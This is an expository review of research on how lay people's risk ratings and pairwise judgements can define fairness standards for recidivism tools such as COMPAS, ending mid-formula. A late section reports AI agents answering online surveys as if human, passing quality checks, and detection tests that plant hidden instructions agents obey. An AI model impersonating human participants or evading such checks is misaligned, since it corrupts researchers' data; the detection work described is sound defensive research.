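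Nguyen and colleagues asked 234 participants which facts a risk tool should use. Of these, 91.5% thought it should use criminal history, but only 35.5% thought it should use age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. Yet Tan and colleagues found that age was the second most important influence on the predictions of Dressel and Farid's participants. The two groups were different people, so nobody has shown that the same person objected to using age and then used it. Still, unless Dressel and Farid's participants were unusually willing to let a tool use age, many of them must have relied on a fact that they would not want a tool to use.

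### When people see how well a fact predicts

Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) collected a different kind of answer in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*. They recruited 90 Mechanical Turk workers, 30 working alone and 60 in groups of three. A chatbot showed the workers graphs of how each of 11 facts about a defendant was related to recidivism. The workers then voted on whether to keep each fact in a prediction model or remove it because it might introduce unwanted bias.

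About 93% voted to keep the number of earlier charges and 87% to keep age. Majorities in both led and leaderless groups voted to remove race, but a majority of the people working alone did not. These results differ greatly from the 35.5% and 6.0% in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. The questions differed, and so did the samples (Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a bachelor's degree), but the graphs probably mattered too. One participant wrote about race: "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie."

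Another participant considered juvenile charges relevant but was very uncomfortable with letting them follow a person into adulthood. Both were weighing predictive value against fairness. A rating of risk would at most record the result of that weighing, and probably wouldn't do even that, since raters are asked only for a prediction.

Two of the 11 graphs were fake and depicted tall and left-handed defendants as reoffending more. Most participants voted to remove both height and dominant hand, and only 13% wanted to keep dominant hand. Van Berkel and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the task. But the votes don't show whether people disbelieved the graphs or thought it unfair to penalise someone for being left-handed.

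Direct questions about fairness have their own weakness, because the answers depend partly on how information is presented, but the answers are at least about fairness. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, found in a study of 80 crowd workers that the choice of graph changed how fair people thought a predictor was. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, had more than 160 Mechanical Turk workers judge a model trained on the Broward data, and found that some styles of explanation made it seem less fair than others did.

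### Youth as a risk and as an excuse

Age can affect judgements in opposite ways depending on the question. When Nguyen and colleagues included the defendants' ages in their pairs, 66 of the written explanations they analysed mentioned age. In 62% of these, participants used age to defend the different risk labels as fair, mostly on the grounds that younger people are more likely to reoffend.

In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019) asked instead who deserved leniency. They showed each of 90 Mechanical Turk workers 25 pairs of defendants based on the Broward data, and told them whether each defendant had later reoffended. They used the workers' choices to estimate how much each fact counted for or against a defendant.

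| Fact about the defendant | Average weight (positive means more deserving of leniency) |
| --- | --- |
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 |
| Reoffended within two years | −0.41 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Not white | +0.11 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |

On average, participants thought that being under 25 made a defendant more deserving of leniency, though older participants counted youth slightly against a defendant. Younger people are also more likely to be arrested again. Someone who knows this and thinks young defendants deserve leniency would give a 20-year-old a high risk rating and still want the court to go easy on him. Reading that rating as a view about fairness would wrongly suggest that this person wanted the court to be harsher.

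Participants gave a felony charge about as much weight as reoffending, even though they already knew who had reoffended and so had no risk left to estimate. They were evidently considering what a defendant deserved for the current offence as well as what he might do next. The instructions described the decisions as sentencing decisions, which would explain this. The charge might have counted for less if the question had been about bail.

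Yaghini and colleagues point out that common group fairness measures involve a similar assumption. An auditor who requires equal false positive and false negative rates treats a defendant's later behaviour as the measure of what he deserved. Participants in their study thought other things mattered too.

### What the rearrest label rewards

Even if a rater wants only to predict crime, researchers check the predictions against arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that the resulting errors are related to race. They also cite research showing that arrest rates for violent offences vary with race, so counting only violent crimes doesn't solve the problem.

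Suppose that 100 people live under heavy policing and another 100 under light policing, and that 60 people in each group commit a new crime within two years. Police arrest 54 of the 60 in the heavily policed group, 36 of the 60 in the other, and nobody who is innocent. One rater predicts a new crime for each of the 200 people, while another predicts new crimes only for people in the heavily policed group.

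| | "Yes" for everyone | "Yes" only under heavy policing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right about new crimes | 120 of 200 = 60% | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| Right about new arrests | 90 of 200 = 45% | 118 of 200 = 59% |

The rater who treats the groups differently is worse at predicting crime but much better at predicting arrests. A researcher with only the arrest records would consider this rater more accurate and might pay them a larger bonus. A distance learned from this rater's ratings would place the two groups far apart even though they behaved identically. An audit using that distance would accept a tool that gave the heavily policed group higher scores. Fabris and colleagues warn in general terms that biased data can lead to wrong estimates of an algorithm's fairness as well as its accuracy.

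The vignettes do not mention patrols, but they can still reflect heavy policing, because it also produces longer records. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested black men all the time for trivial things. To her, three earlier arrests were a bad sign for a white man but suggested only that a black man had been living in the city. A participant who shared this view could not apply it to a vignette that leaves out race. If the vignette did include race, discounting a black defendant's arrests could improve the participant's predictions of crime but lower their measured accuracy, as long as the policing stayed the same.

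It is hard to know how much this matters in Broward County. Bao and colleagues note that researchers in some fields supplement arrest records with people's own reports of their offending, but the Broward data include no such reports. The 62% accuracy of Wang and colleagues' participants doesn't help answer the question, because it was measured against the same arrests.

### The missing test

Researchers could test the assumption directly by having the same people rate the risk of individual defendants and then judge whether pairs of those defendants should be treated the same. Searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found no study that did both, though four come close.

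| Study | Did participants rate risk? | What they judged about treatment | In pairs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Whether to grant bail | No |
| Yaghini and colleagues | No, they saw who had reoffended | Who deserved more leniency | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No, they saw a model's labels | Whether different labels were fair | Yes |
| Shah | No, they saw a model's scores | Whether a score gap was acceptable | Yes |

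The bail answers that Wang and colleagues collected allow a rough check of whether participants treated defendants with the same risk rating alike. On average, participants granted bail to 43% of the defendants they rated "likely" to reoffend. A participant who granted bail at exactly that rate would have treated two such defendants alike about half the time (0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51). Participants who almost always or almost never granted bail at that rating were more consistent, so the true average is higher. However, a bail decision about one person is not a judgement that two people deserve the same treatment.

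Researchers could test this properly by first having participants rate perhaps 100 defendants, with no feedback and no accuracy bonus. Some days later, participants would see pairs of these defendants and say whether a court should treat the two alike. Each participant might have rated the two defendants equally in half the pairs and at least two points apart in the rest. If ratings encode a standard of fairness, participants should favor equal treatment much more often for the pairs they had rated equally. Repeating some pairs would show how consistent the fairness answers are, and that consistency limits how well anything could predict them.

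The researchers should also check whether a participant's own ratings predict these answers better than a stranger's ratings or the COMPAS scores do. If they don't, the ratings may still reflect widely shared ideas about risk, but they reveal little about that participant's standard of fairness.

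## What do people answer when asked about fair treatment directly?

Researchers can ask people directly about fair treatment instead of inferring their views from their risk ratings. Participants can say whether a tool should treat two defendants the same, which of two defendants is more like a third, or whether a particular gap between two scores is acceptable. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) favors questions about pairs of people over questions about groups because the answers depend less on participants' mathematical ability. Participants can judge whether two defendants deserve the same treatment without knowing what a false positive rate is.

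### Turning answers into constraints

In Jung and colleagues' framework, participants can require that two defendants, A and B, get the same treatment or that one do at least as well as the other, but they cannot say what either defendant should get. A tool that marks both A and B as high risk therefore meets a requirement of equal treatment just as well as one that marks both as low risk. Jung and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly at a campus protest, because they hit him without provocation but were doing the same to everyone else.

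The answers become constraints on a new model, which should make as few errors as possible in predicting rearrest while respecting what participants required. The model is a random mixture of simple classifiers, so each defendant x has a probability h(x) of getting the favourable prediction. If a participant requires that defendant j do at least as well as defendant i, the model must satisfy

h(i) − h(j) ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ.

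Equal treatment imposes this in both directions. The number γ is a gap that the model may leave between any two defendants at no cost, and αᵢⱼ is the excess beyond it for this pair. A second condition limits the average excess:

(1 / number of pairs) × Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ ≤ η,

where wᵢⱼ is the share of participants who made the requirement.

Suppose A has an 80% chance of the favourable prediction and B has a 50% chance, and half the participants require that B do at least as well as A. The gap is 0.3, so if γ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2. This counts as 0.1 because only half the participants required it. If there are ten pairs and no other violations, the average is 0.01, so the model is acceptable if η is 0.02 but not if it is 0.005. γ therefore allows small gaps in every pair, while η allows a few large violations as long as the model mostly meets the other requirements.

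To find the best model, the algorithm puts a price on each requirement and repeats two steps:

1. It trains a classifier that minimises prediction errors plus the prices of any violated requirements.
2. It raises the prices of requirements that the classifier violates by more than the allowance and lowers the others.

If the classifier keeps favouring A over B, the algorithm raises the penalty for favouring A and lowers the penalty for favouring B. The final model is an equal mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that its error rate can get as close as desired to the lowest possible one if the first step always finds the best classifier under the current penalties. No fast method can guarantee that, so in practice they use a shortcut that usually works well. With real answers, the algorithm settled within about 1,000 rounds.

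### What 43 students required

The participants were 43 undergraduates at a research university. Each saw 50 random pairs of Broward defendants. They were shown each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and whether the charge was a felony, but not whether the defendant was later arrested. Jung and colleagues gave no guidance on what fairness meant. Because participants knew each defendant's race, they could discount black defendants' records if they thought heavy policing had inflated them.

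The study was simpler than the framework. Participants said whether the two defendants in a pair should get equal treatment, and the algorithm used only the pairs for which they said yes. This produced 1,432 constraints, or about 33 per participant.

Jung and colleagues first fitted models to each participant's answers separately. They set η to zero, so that every constrained pair had to be within γ, and varied γ. With no constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of defendants. The constraints raised this error rate by very different amounts for different participants. For some, the model could become much fairer by their own standard with only slightly more errors. For others, each increase in fairness reduced accuracy about as much as mixing in random guesses would have.

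At a γ of 0.3, participants who had required equal treatment for more pairs tended to get less accurate models, with a correlation of 0.69. But even among those with about 16 constraints, error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points. The error rate was less closely correlated, at 0.49, with the number of constrained pairs in which only one defendant was later arrested, even though a model that treats such a pair alike must misclassify one of the defendants.

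Some of the variation may have come from differences between the pairs rather than between the participants. The 5,829 defendants in the study's file form about 17 million possible pairs, so if each participant got a separate random draw, hardly any two participants judged the same pair. Two people with identical views could then get very different error rates because one saw harder pairs. Showing every participant the same pairs would have separated the two explanations.

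The worst error rate, 50%, is also higher than it should be. A model that predicts no rearrest for everyone treats every pair equally and is wrong only about the 46% of defendants who were rearrested, so the best model that satisfies a participant's constraints can't have an error rate above 46%. The shortcut in the training step probably missed the best model in the hardest cases, which would make some participants' views seem to reduce accuracy more than they do.

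Jung and colleagues then pooled all 1,432 constraints, set γ to zero and varied η. They reached the unconstrained error rate of 32% while violating the average constraint by only about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty, and that the most accurate model already satisfied the rest.

How impressive the 25% figure is depends on whether each pair counts as one constraint or two. A model that marks somewhat under half of all defendants as high risk will give different predictions to the two defendants in nearly half of all random pairs. If each pair counts as one constraint, 25% means that participants mostly asked for equal treatment where an accurate model would give it anyway. But in the formal version, equal treatment is two constraints, one in each direction, and a pair with different predictions violates only one of them. On that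 count, 25% of constraints would be about half of the pairs, which is no better than chance.

Models that came closer to meeting participants' requirements tended to have a smaller gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the constraints push everyone's predictions together, and a model that gave everyone the same probability would have no gap. The correlation was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

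Jung and colleagues call the findings preliminary and warn against using them to change COMPAS, because the students had no stake in it. They present the study as a template for similar research with people affected by such tools, like prison inmates.

### Asking who is closer to whom

A requirement to treat two defendants equally applies only to that pair and doesn't specify how different any other two defendants are. Ilvento aims to recover the distance d between all pairs by questioning a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field well. It is easier for people to say whether A is closer to B or to C than to say how far apart two defendants are on a scale from 0 to 1. People rarely make such numerical judgements, and the numbers become harder to keep consistent as they accumulate. Ilvento's method therefore uses many comparisons and only a few numerical questions.

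It starts by choosing one defendant, r, as a reference point. If the arbiter's distances from r to x and from r to y are known, the difference between them can't exceed the distance between x and y:

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The left side can therefore replace d in the fairness condition. It may be smaller than d, which would make the condition stricter, but a tool that satisfies the stricter condition also satisfies the original one.

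The arbiter next finds every defendant's distance from r. With 200 defendants, the arbiter first sorts the other 199 from nearest to furthest by answering questions such as "Is r closer to x or to y?" An efficient sorting method needs at most about 1,340 answers. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last defendants in the list. If these differ by no more than a chosen margin, such as 0.1, everyone in between must also fall within that range, so the method can give them all the lower value. Otherwise, the method cuts the list in half and repeats this step for each half. If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method needs about 32 numerical answers instead of 199.

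With a single reference point r, two defendants who are both 0.4 from r get an estimated distance of zero, though they could be as much as 0.8 apart. Ilvento proposes repeating the procedure with several reference points and using the largest estimate for each pair. Choosing the reference points at random works well if many defendants have close neighbours.

Underestimating distances is safe for a tool builder but less safe for an auditor. If the estimate for a pair is 0.1 and the arbiter's real distance is 0.3, a score gap of 0.2 would fail the audit even though the arbiter would accept it. An auditor would need to check failures with the arbiter before reporting them.

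The main results also assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree, with no explicit bias, changes of mind or inconsistent answers. In a relaxed version, the arbiter can call a comparison too close to decide and can give somewhat inaccurate numbers. Ilvento notes that the yes-or-no answers about equal treatment in the study by Jung and colleagues fit this version, with a very wide range of distances that are too close to call. But because the relaxed version limits how wrong an answer can be, it doesn't cover a participant who occasionally clicks the wrong button.

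### Learning from mistaken answers

Olson and colleagues published a method in May 2026 that allows for such mistakes and needs no numerical answers. It learns a Mahalanobis distance from triplet comparisons, assuming that people make more mistakes when the comparison is close. The probability of answering that i is closer to j than to k is

exp(d²(i, k)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse contests between pairs of competitors. If the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 2, people answer correctly 73% of the time. If the squared distances are 1 and 4, they answer correctly 95% of the time. If the distances are equal, both answers are equally likely.

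The natural way to fit the matrix is gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to make the observed answers more probable. It can get stuck if the first guess is bad, so Olson and colleagues roughly estimate all the pairwise distances first and turn the estimates into a starting matrix. They prove that if the answers follow the model, the result approaches the true matrix as the number of people compared and the number of adjustments grow.

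Olson and colleagues simulated every answer in their experiments by generating a random "true" matrix and drawing answers from the Bradley-Terry model. Some experiments use invented people and others use real records on employment, credit card default, diabetes and other subjects, but none uses the COMPAS data. The results show that the method can recover a distance from noisy answers when both the distance and the noise have the form it assumes. The experiments do not test whether people judging defendants have such a distance in mind or make mistakes in this pattern.

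The number of answers needed is another obstacle. The experiments with invented data compared 120 people and included each possible triplet with probability one half. By the paper's definition of a triplet, that is about 840,000 answers, which would take nearly 1,200 hours at five seconds each. A smaller share of the triplets might be enough, but the experiments don't show how much smaller.

Olson and colleagues also trained classifiers to be fair by the learned distance, then checked their fairness by the true one. On a measure that averages over people, the two assessments differed by less than 1% in all five main settings. The original definition of individual fairness depends instead on the worst pair, the one with the largest score gap relative to its distance. On that measure, the assessments differed by about 1% to 160%. For the credit card data, the largest ratio of score gap to distance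 was 2.47 by the learned distance and 0.95 by the true one. The differences on this second measure matter more to an auditor looking for particular pairs that a tool treats unfairly.

Unlike the methods Wang and colleagues used, this one gives distances a natural scale, because people answer more consistently when the difference in squared distance is larger. But the scale measures how reliably people can tell who is closer, and it doesn't determine how far apart two defendants' scores are allowed to be.

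### How large a gap is acceptable?

Shah reports two surveys, the first on which defendants are similar and the second on how much their scores may differ. Both use the Broward data and treat black and white defendants as separate populations.

In the first survey, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of defendants from each population. They read each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history and answered "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" The instructions defined similar defendants as those comparable enough that significantly different risk scores would be unfair. A "yes" was therefore a judgement about fairness, unlike a risk rating. Shah left race off the cards, but the task heading named the population, so annotators knew the defendants' race anyway.

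Shah took the majority answer for each pair, counting ties as "not similar", and fitted a Mahalanobis distance to each population. The model for the probability that the majority calls a pair similar is

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (1 − d))).

At a distance of 1, the majority has a 50% chance of calling two defendants similar. The chance rises to 73% at a distance of 0.8 and falls to 27% at 1.2.

For the second survey, Shah recruited 30 Black and 30 white respondents on Prolific. Each judged 200 pairs of defendants of their own race, for a total of 12,000 answers. All pairs had a fitted distance of at most 1. Respondents saw both profiles, each defendant's risk score from a simple regression, and the difference between the scores. They then said whether that difference was acceptable for similarly situated defendants.

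A respondent's tolerance is the gap between similar defendants' scores that they would accept half the time, according to a curve fitted to their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median tolerance was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents. Either median is strict enough that a tool with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, which are 0.11 apart, would have to give similar defendants exactly the same score.

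The evidence that the two groups differ is weak. Shah also calculated a second measure of tolerance, based on the largest gap below which a respondent accepted at least 90% of differences. With this measure, the medians were 0.035 and 0.060, and the difference did not reach the usual 95% confidence level.

An interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −0.035 to 0.075, so the true difference could be zero or in the opposite direction. With the first kind of tolerance, the result was borderline, at p = .05. A randomly chosen white respondent would have a higher tolerance than a randomly chosen Black respondent about 58% of the time. Individuals within each group differed far more than the groups did. By the second measure, the middle half of Black respondents ranged from 0.020 to 0.100, and that of white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178.

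Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups judged different defendants. White respondents might have been more tolerant in general, or people of either race might have accepted larger gaps between the white defendants in the survey. Having both groups judge both sets of defendants would have shown which explanation was right. Shah's published materials don't include individual answers, so other researchers can't investigate further.

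The instructions also overstated the first survey's findings by telling respondents that it had confirmed each pair as similar. The pairs were chosen using the fitted distance, and the first survey's annotators may not have seen them. For a pair at a distance just under 1, the model gives little more than an even chance that a majority would have called the two defendants similar. Some respondents may have rejected or accepted a gap because they saw that the defendants were not much alike. Agreement was moderate in both surveys, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 to 0.55 for similarity and 0.40 to 0.43 for tolerance.

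### Comparing defendants of different races

Neither of Shah's surveys asked anyone to compare a black defendant with a white one. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, consider it virtually impossible to make such comparisons without introducing historical bias. They propose ranking people within each group and treating those with the same relative rank as equally deserving. For example, the riskiest tenth of black defendants would count as similar to the riskiest tenth of everyone else.

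Lahoti and colleagues simulated the fairness judgements for COMPAS by sorting defendants in each group by their COMPAS scores. If the middle black defendant had a score of 5 and the middle defendant of other races had a 3, the method would require the same treatment for both. The paper explains the simulation later on, but its abstract says that the judgements came from people. For their other real dataset, on crime in American communities, Lahoti and colleagues did use people's answers, taken from residents' online ratings of their neighbourhoods.

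That may be a defensible policy, and Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on their own assumption about past injustice and disregards the defendants' true risk. They justify this assumption partly by saying that COMPAS scores are not meant for comparisons across groups, which is hard to reconcile with Northpointe's defence that a score means the same thing for everyone. Their model had nearly equal error rates for the two groups on the COMPAS data, which shows what the policy can achieve but not whether the public would choose it.

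Participants in two other studies compared defendants of different races. The students in Jung and colleagues' study saw race on every card. In Nguyen and colleagues' Maryland experiment, participants judged whether it was fair to label one of two similar defendants low risk and the other high risk. The defendants in ten of the 14 pairs differed in race, sex and age group, but some participants saw only one of these facts and others saw none.

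| Fact shown besides charge and record | Votes that the different labels were fair |
| --- | --- |
| None | 54.0% |
| Sex | 54.2% |
| Race | 55.9% |
| Age group | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Only 13 of the written explanations Nguyen and colleagues analysed mentioned race, and in 11 of those the participant called the labels unfair and gave race no weight. One wrote that it "shouldn't be a factor in deciding." Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some people may have absorbed a norm against considering race. Such people would also not use race to discount a record lengthened by heavy policing, even if the question allowed them to.

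### What each question costs and captures

The next table compares the question formats, including risk ratings. It lists how many profiles a participant has to read for each answer, which is a rough measure of effort.

| Question | Profiles per answer | What the answer provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is this person to reoffend? | 1 | A position on a scale | Whether risk should decide treatment |
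| Should these two get the same treatment? | 2 | A requirement for one pair | How large a gap would be tolerable |
| Is A more like B or C? | 3 | The order of two distances | Whether any of the three are alike |
| How far apart are A and B? | 2 | A distance | What score gap that distance permits |
| Is this score gap acceptable? | 2, with scores | A limit on one gap | Which other pairs are similar |
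| Are these different labels fair? | 2, with labels | A verdict on a tool's decision | How large the gap behind the labels is |

Direct questions take more reading per answer than ratings do, which probably explains why the studies have been small. Participants who read 600 profiles could give 600 ratings, 300 answers about pairs or 200 triplet comparisons. Each rating also gives more information, since it places a defendant relative to everyone else the participant has rated. *Effort-aware Fairness* notes that online experiments typically need hundreds of participants for a statistically significant result.

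The cited average at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, is 224 participants. Nguyen and colleagues recruited about that many, but Jung and colleagues had 43 and Shah's first survey had ten annotators. *Effort-aware Fairness* favours pairs because they are simple, not because they are economical.

Mistakes do more damage in some formats than in others. When Jung and colleagues set η to zero, a careless "equal" constrained the model as much as a considered one. Shah's majority votes protect against this but need ten answers per pair. Olson and colleagues' method tolerates mistakes by collecting a huge number of comparisons. Numerical distances are probably the noisiest format, which is why Ilvento uses so few. Labels create a different problem. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold for "high risk" at a predicted risk of about 0.40, so two people with scores of 0.39 and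 0.41 would have had opposite labels, just like two people with scores of 0.10 and 0.90. Participants could not tell these cases apart, whereas Shah's respondents saw the scores.

When asked directly about treatment, participants can express views that don't fit on a single scale of risk. They can ask for equal treatment of two defendants who pose different risks, or set no requirement when a comparison makes no sense. Triplet comparisons don't offer either choice, because a participant has to say which of two defendants is closer to a third even if all three are practically identical or have nothing in common.

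If a researcher can ask only one kind of direct question, similarity seems the better choice. Once an auditor knows which defendants are similar, a tool that gives them equal scores will satisfy any tolerance. Tolerance answers only determine how unequal those scores can remain. Shah proves that in one constructed family of cases, a fixed number of similarity answers is enough to correct the scores with at most twice the smallest possible change, however many defendants there are. In the same family, getting close to the smallest possible change requires a number of tolerance answers that grows with the square of the number of defendants.

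Participants' answers about pairs can also imply judgements they didn't make. For example, if ten defendants are ordered so that each has a slightly longer record than the one before, a participant might want equal treatment for every pair of neighbours but not for the first and the last. A model that has to follow those answers exactly must give all ten the same score. If neighbours' scores are allowed to differ by up to 0.039, the first and last scores can differ by up to 0.35.

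## How can careless answers be told from real disagreement?

Two participants who disagree about a pair of defendants may have different ideas of fairness, or one of them may not have read the profiles. An auditor needs to know which, because removing or averaging out careless answers brings the results closer to what people think, while doing the same to a sincere minority view misrepresents the participants.

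### What the usual checks catch

An attention check is a question with a known answer, placed among the real questions to find participants who are not reading. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) disguised theirs as ordinary vignettes. A sentence in the description stated whether police had rearrested the person within three years, and the participant only had to repeat this. The software chose at random between "was" and "was not", so someone who missed the sentence had a 50% chance of answering correctly, whatever they thought of the defendant. The chance of passing by luck is 12.5% for three such checks and about 3% for five.

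Wang and colleagues used five checks and a minimum time of 45 minutes, and excluded nine of their 29 participants. If each check had two options, a pure guesser had about a 3% chance of passing all five. But requiring five correct answers also removes some careful people, since someone who gets each check right 98% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least one. The checks mainly remove people who read almost nothing, because many skimmers pass. Someone who notices each check 80% of the time and guesses otherwise gets each one right 90% of the time, and all five 59% of the time.

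A minimum completion time catches people who click too fast to have read the text. The 45-minute minimum averages 13.5 seconds for each of 200 vignettes, with three questions on each, which is close to an ordinary pace. Fogliato's participants, who had all passed the attention checks, took a median of about 12 seconds to read a vignette and answer two questions, excluding cases they judged twice. At that speed, a person would finish 200 vignettes in 41 minutes and fall short of the minimum.

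Total time is also a poor measure of attention. Fogliato and colleagues timed each vignette separately and found that participants spent an average of 12% of their time on a single vignette out of 40, probably because they took breaks. A person could therefore rush through 199 vignettes, take a long break, and still meet a 45-minute minimum. The alternative is to set a minimum time for each vignette. Fogliato and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than one second on any vignette, which removed fewer than ten people.

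Accuracy identifies careless participants only in extreme cases, because careful participants are often wrong on this task too. The correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.3, mostly because a few people were both very fast and very inaccurate.

Repeated items show whether people give the same answer to the same vignette twice. They measure consistency rather than attention. An attentive person may answer a hard case differently the second time, and someone who answers "yes" to everything without reading is perfectly consistent. Repeated items are mainly useful for showing how much of the variation in answers comes from people changing their own answers.

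Researchers can also compare two answers a participant gives about the same defendant. Fogliato and colleagues asked for both a probability of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction. Only 32% of participants always predicted rearrest when they put the probability above 50% and no rearrest when they put it below. When participants put the probability below 50%, they still predicted rearrest 26% of the time. Someone who thinks missing a reoffender is worse than raising a false alarm might sensibly answer "yes" at 40%, but would presumably use the same threshold for every defendant. Most participants did not, so these answers look more like noise, or trouble with percentages, than a considered view. Excluding everyone who didn't consistently follow the 50% cutoff would have removed about two thirds of the sample, all of whom had passed every attention check.

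### Who remains after exclusions

Fogliato and colleagues' survey had three attention checks with two options each, and failing any of them ended the survey. Of the 1,438 people who started, about 900 failed a check, and the final sample was 531. A rough calculation suggests that many inattentive people may have remained. If attentive people never fail and everyone else guesses, seven in eight guessers would fail at least one check, so 900 failures imply about 1,030 guessers, of whom about 130 passed by luck. They would make up a quarter of the final sample. The true share could be lower, because some careful readers surely failed, or higher, because people who are half paying attention pass more often than guessers do. Either way, three two-option checks are not enough when most people who start a survey are inattentive.

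Exclusions can also change whose views the sample represents. In the final sample, 62.5% of participants were men and 80% had a college degree, both higher than in the US population. The survey asked about sex and education near the end, after everyone who failed the checks had left, so the data can't show whether the checks contributed to these imbalances. Asking at the start would have allowed a comparison between those who failed and those who passed.

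In an invented example of what could go wrong, one hundred people say whether two defendants should get the same treatment. More of the people without degrees fail the checks, perhaps because more of them use a phone or read in a second language. Within each group, failing is unrelated to a person's views.

| | With a degree | Without a degree | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who started | 20 of 50 say yes | 32 of 50 say yes | 52 of 100 = 52% |
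| Those who passed | 18 of 45 say yes | 16 of 25 say yes | 34 of 70 = 49% |

The majority view has changed, although nobody changed their mind. A researcher who knew everyone's education could correct for this by giving more weight to the remaining people without degrees.

### When a language model takes the survey

Attention checks are meant to catch careless participants who don't read the question, but a language model reads all of it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys on its own. In 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of quality checks, which included logic puzzles and instructions to follow. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* makes the more general point that researchers designed conventional checks to catch human error.

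How many participants use such agents depends heavily on the platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a preprint in which researchers searched survey responses for text unlikely to come from a human. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, while chatbots the researchers ran themselves did better than people on nearly every measure. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, therefore suspects that the flagged answers came from simple scripted bots of the kind that have existed for decades. Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for the study and built the detector. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the detector.

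The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They ran 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They needed the in-person group because a test that humans often fail would make AI agents seem common on any platform. Five tests caught many agents and hardly any of these people. The ordinary attention check was not one of the five.

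| Test that still works | What gives an AI agent away |
| --- | --- |
| Typing record | Typing that is too fast or even, too few keystrokes, or unusual pasting |
| Reverse shibboleth | Answering questions that people normally can't |
| Hidden instruction to choose an option | Following text that is invisible to people |
| Hidden instruction to write something | The same, in a written answer |
| reCAPTCHA | Using the web page in ways people don't |

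Commercial AI agents given a simple prompt always failed at least one of the five tests, as did 2.4% of people tested in person. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific (12 of 200 people), which isn't significantly different from the in-person rate. It was between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which the researchers used through CloudResearch. Most studies of lay predictions of rearrest recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, but Dressel and Farid, Jung and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues collected their answers before chatbots were in general use, so AI agents answering surveys are a problem for newer studies.

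Suspect answers can change a study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed a test and 1.04 among the rest. On Mechanical Turk, removing the failed responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Judgements about fair treatment are also ethical judgements, and could shift in the same way.

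An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed every one. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

People who take the survey themselves but ask a chatbot for help are harder to catch. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, describe a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, but one answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". They also cite a study in which up to 24% of participants used a language model after the researchers asked them not to. Blocking copy and paste, showing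 instructions as images and adding hidden text all help somewhat, but newer AI tools may get around each one.

Careless answers are harder to detect in vignette studies because participants click and never type. On Mechanical Turk, typing records alone flagged 37% of responses, and all five tests together flagged 41%. The typing test can't be used on a survey that consists of 200 ratings. Asking participants to explain some of their ratings in a sentence or two would provide some typing to check, and the reasons might also show who had thought about the defendants.

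Human fraud is also a problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people traded Mechanical Turk worker identities. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Such people may also falsely claim to meet a study's requirements. Wang and colleagues, for example, wanted former jurors and relied on participants' own reports that they had served.

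Guessing makes participants agree less with each other. Using chatbots to answer probably makes them agree more, since Rilla and colleagues note that chatbots' answers vary less than people's. High agreement is therefore no longer good evidence that careful people share a view.

### How Fleiss' kappa measures agreement

Researchers usually report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

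κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

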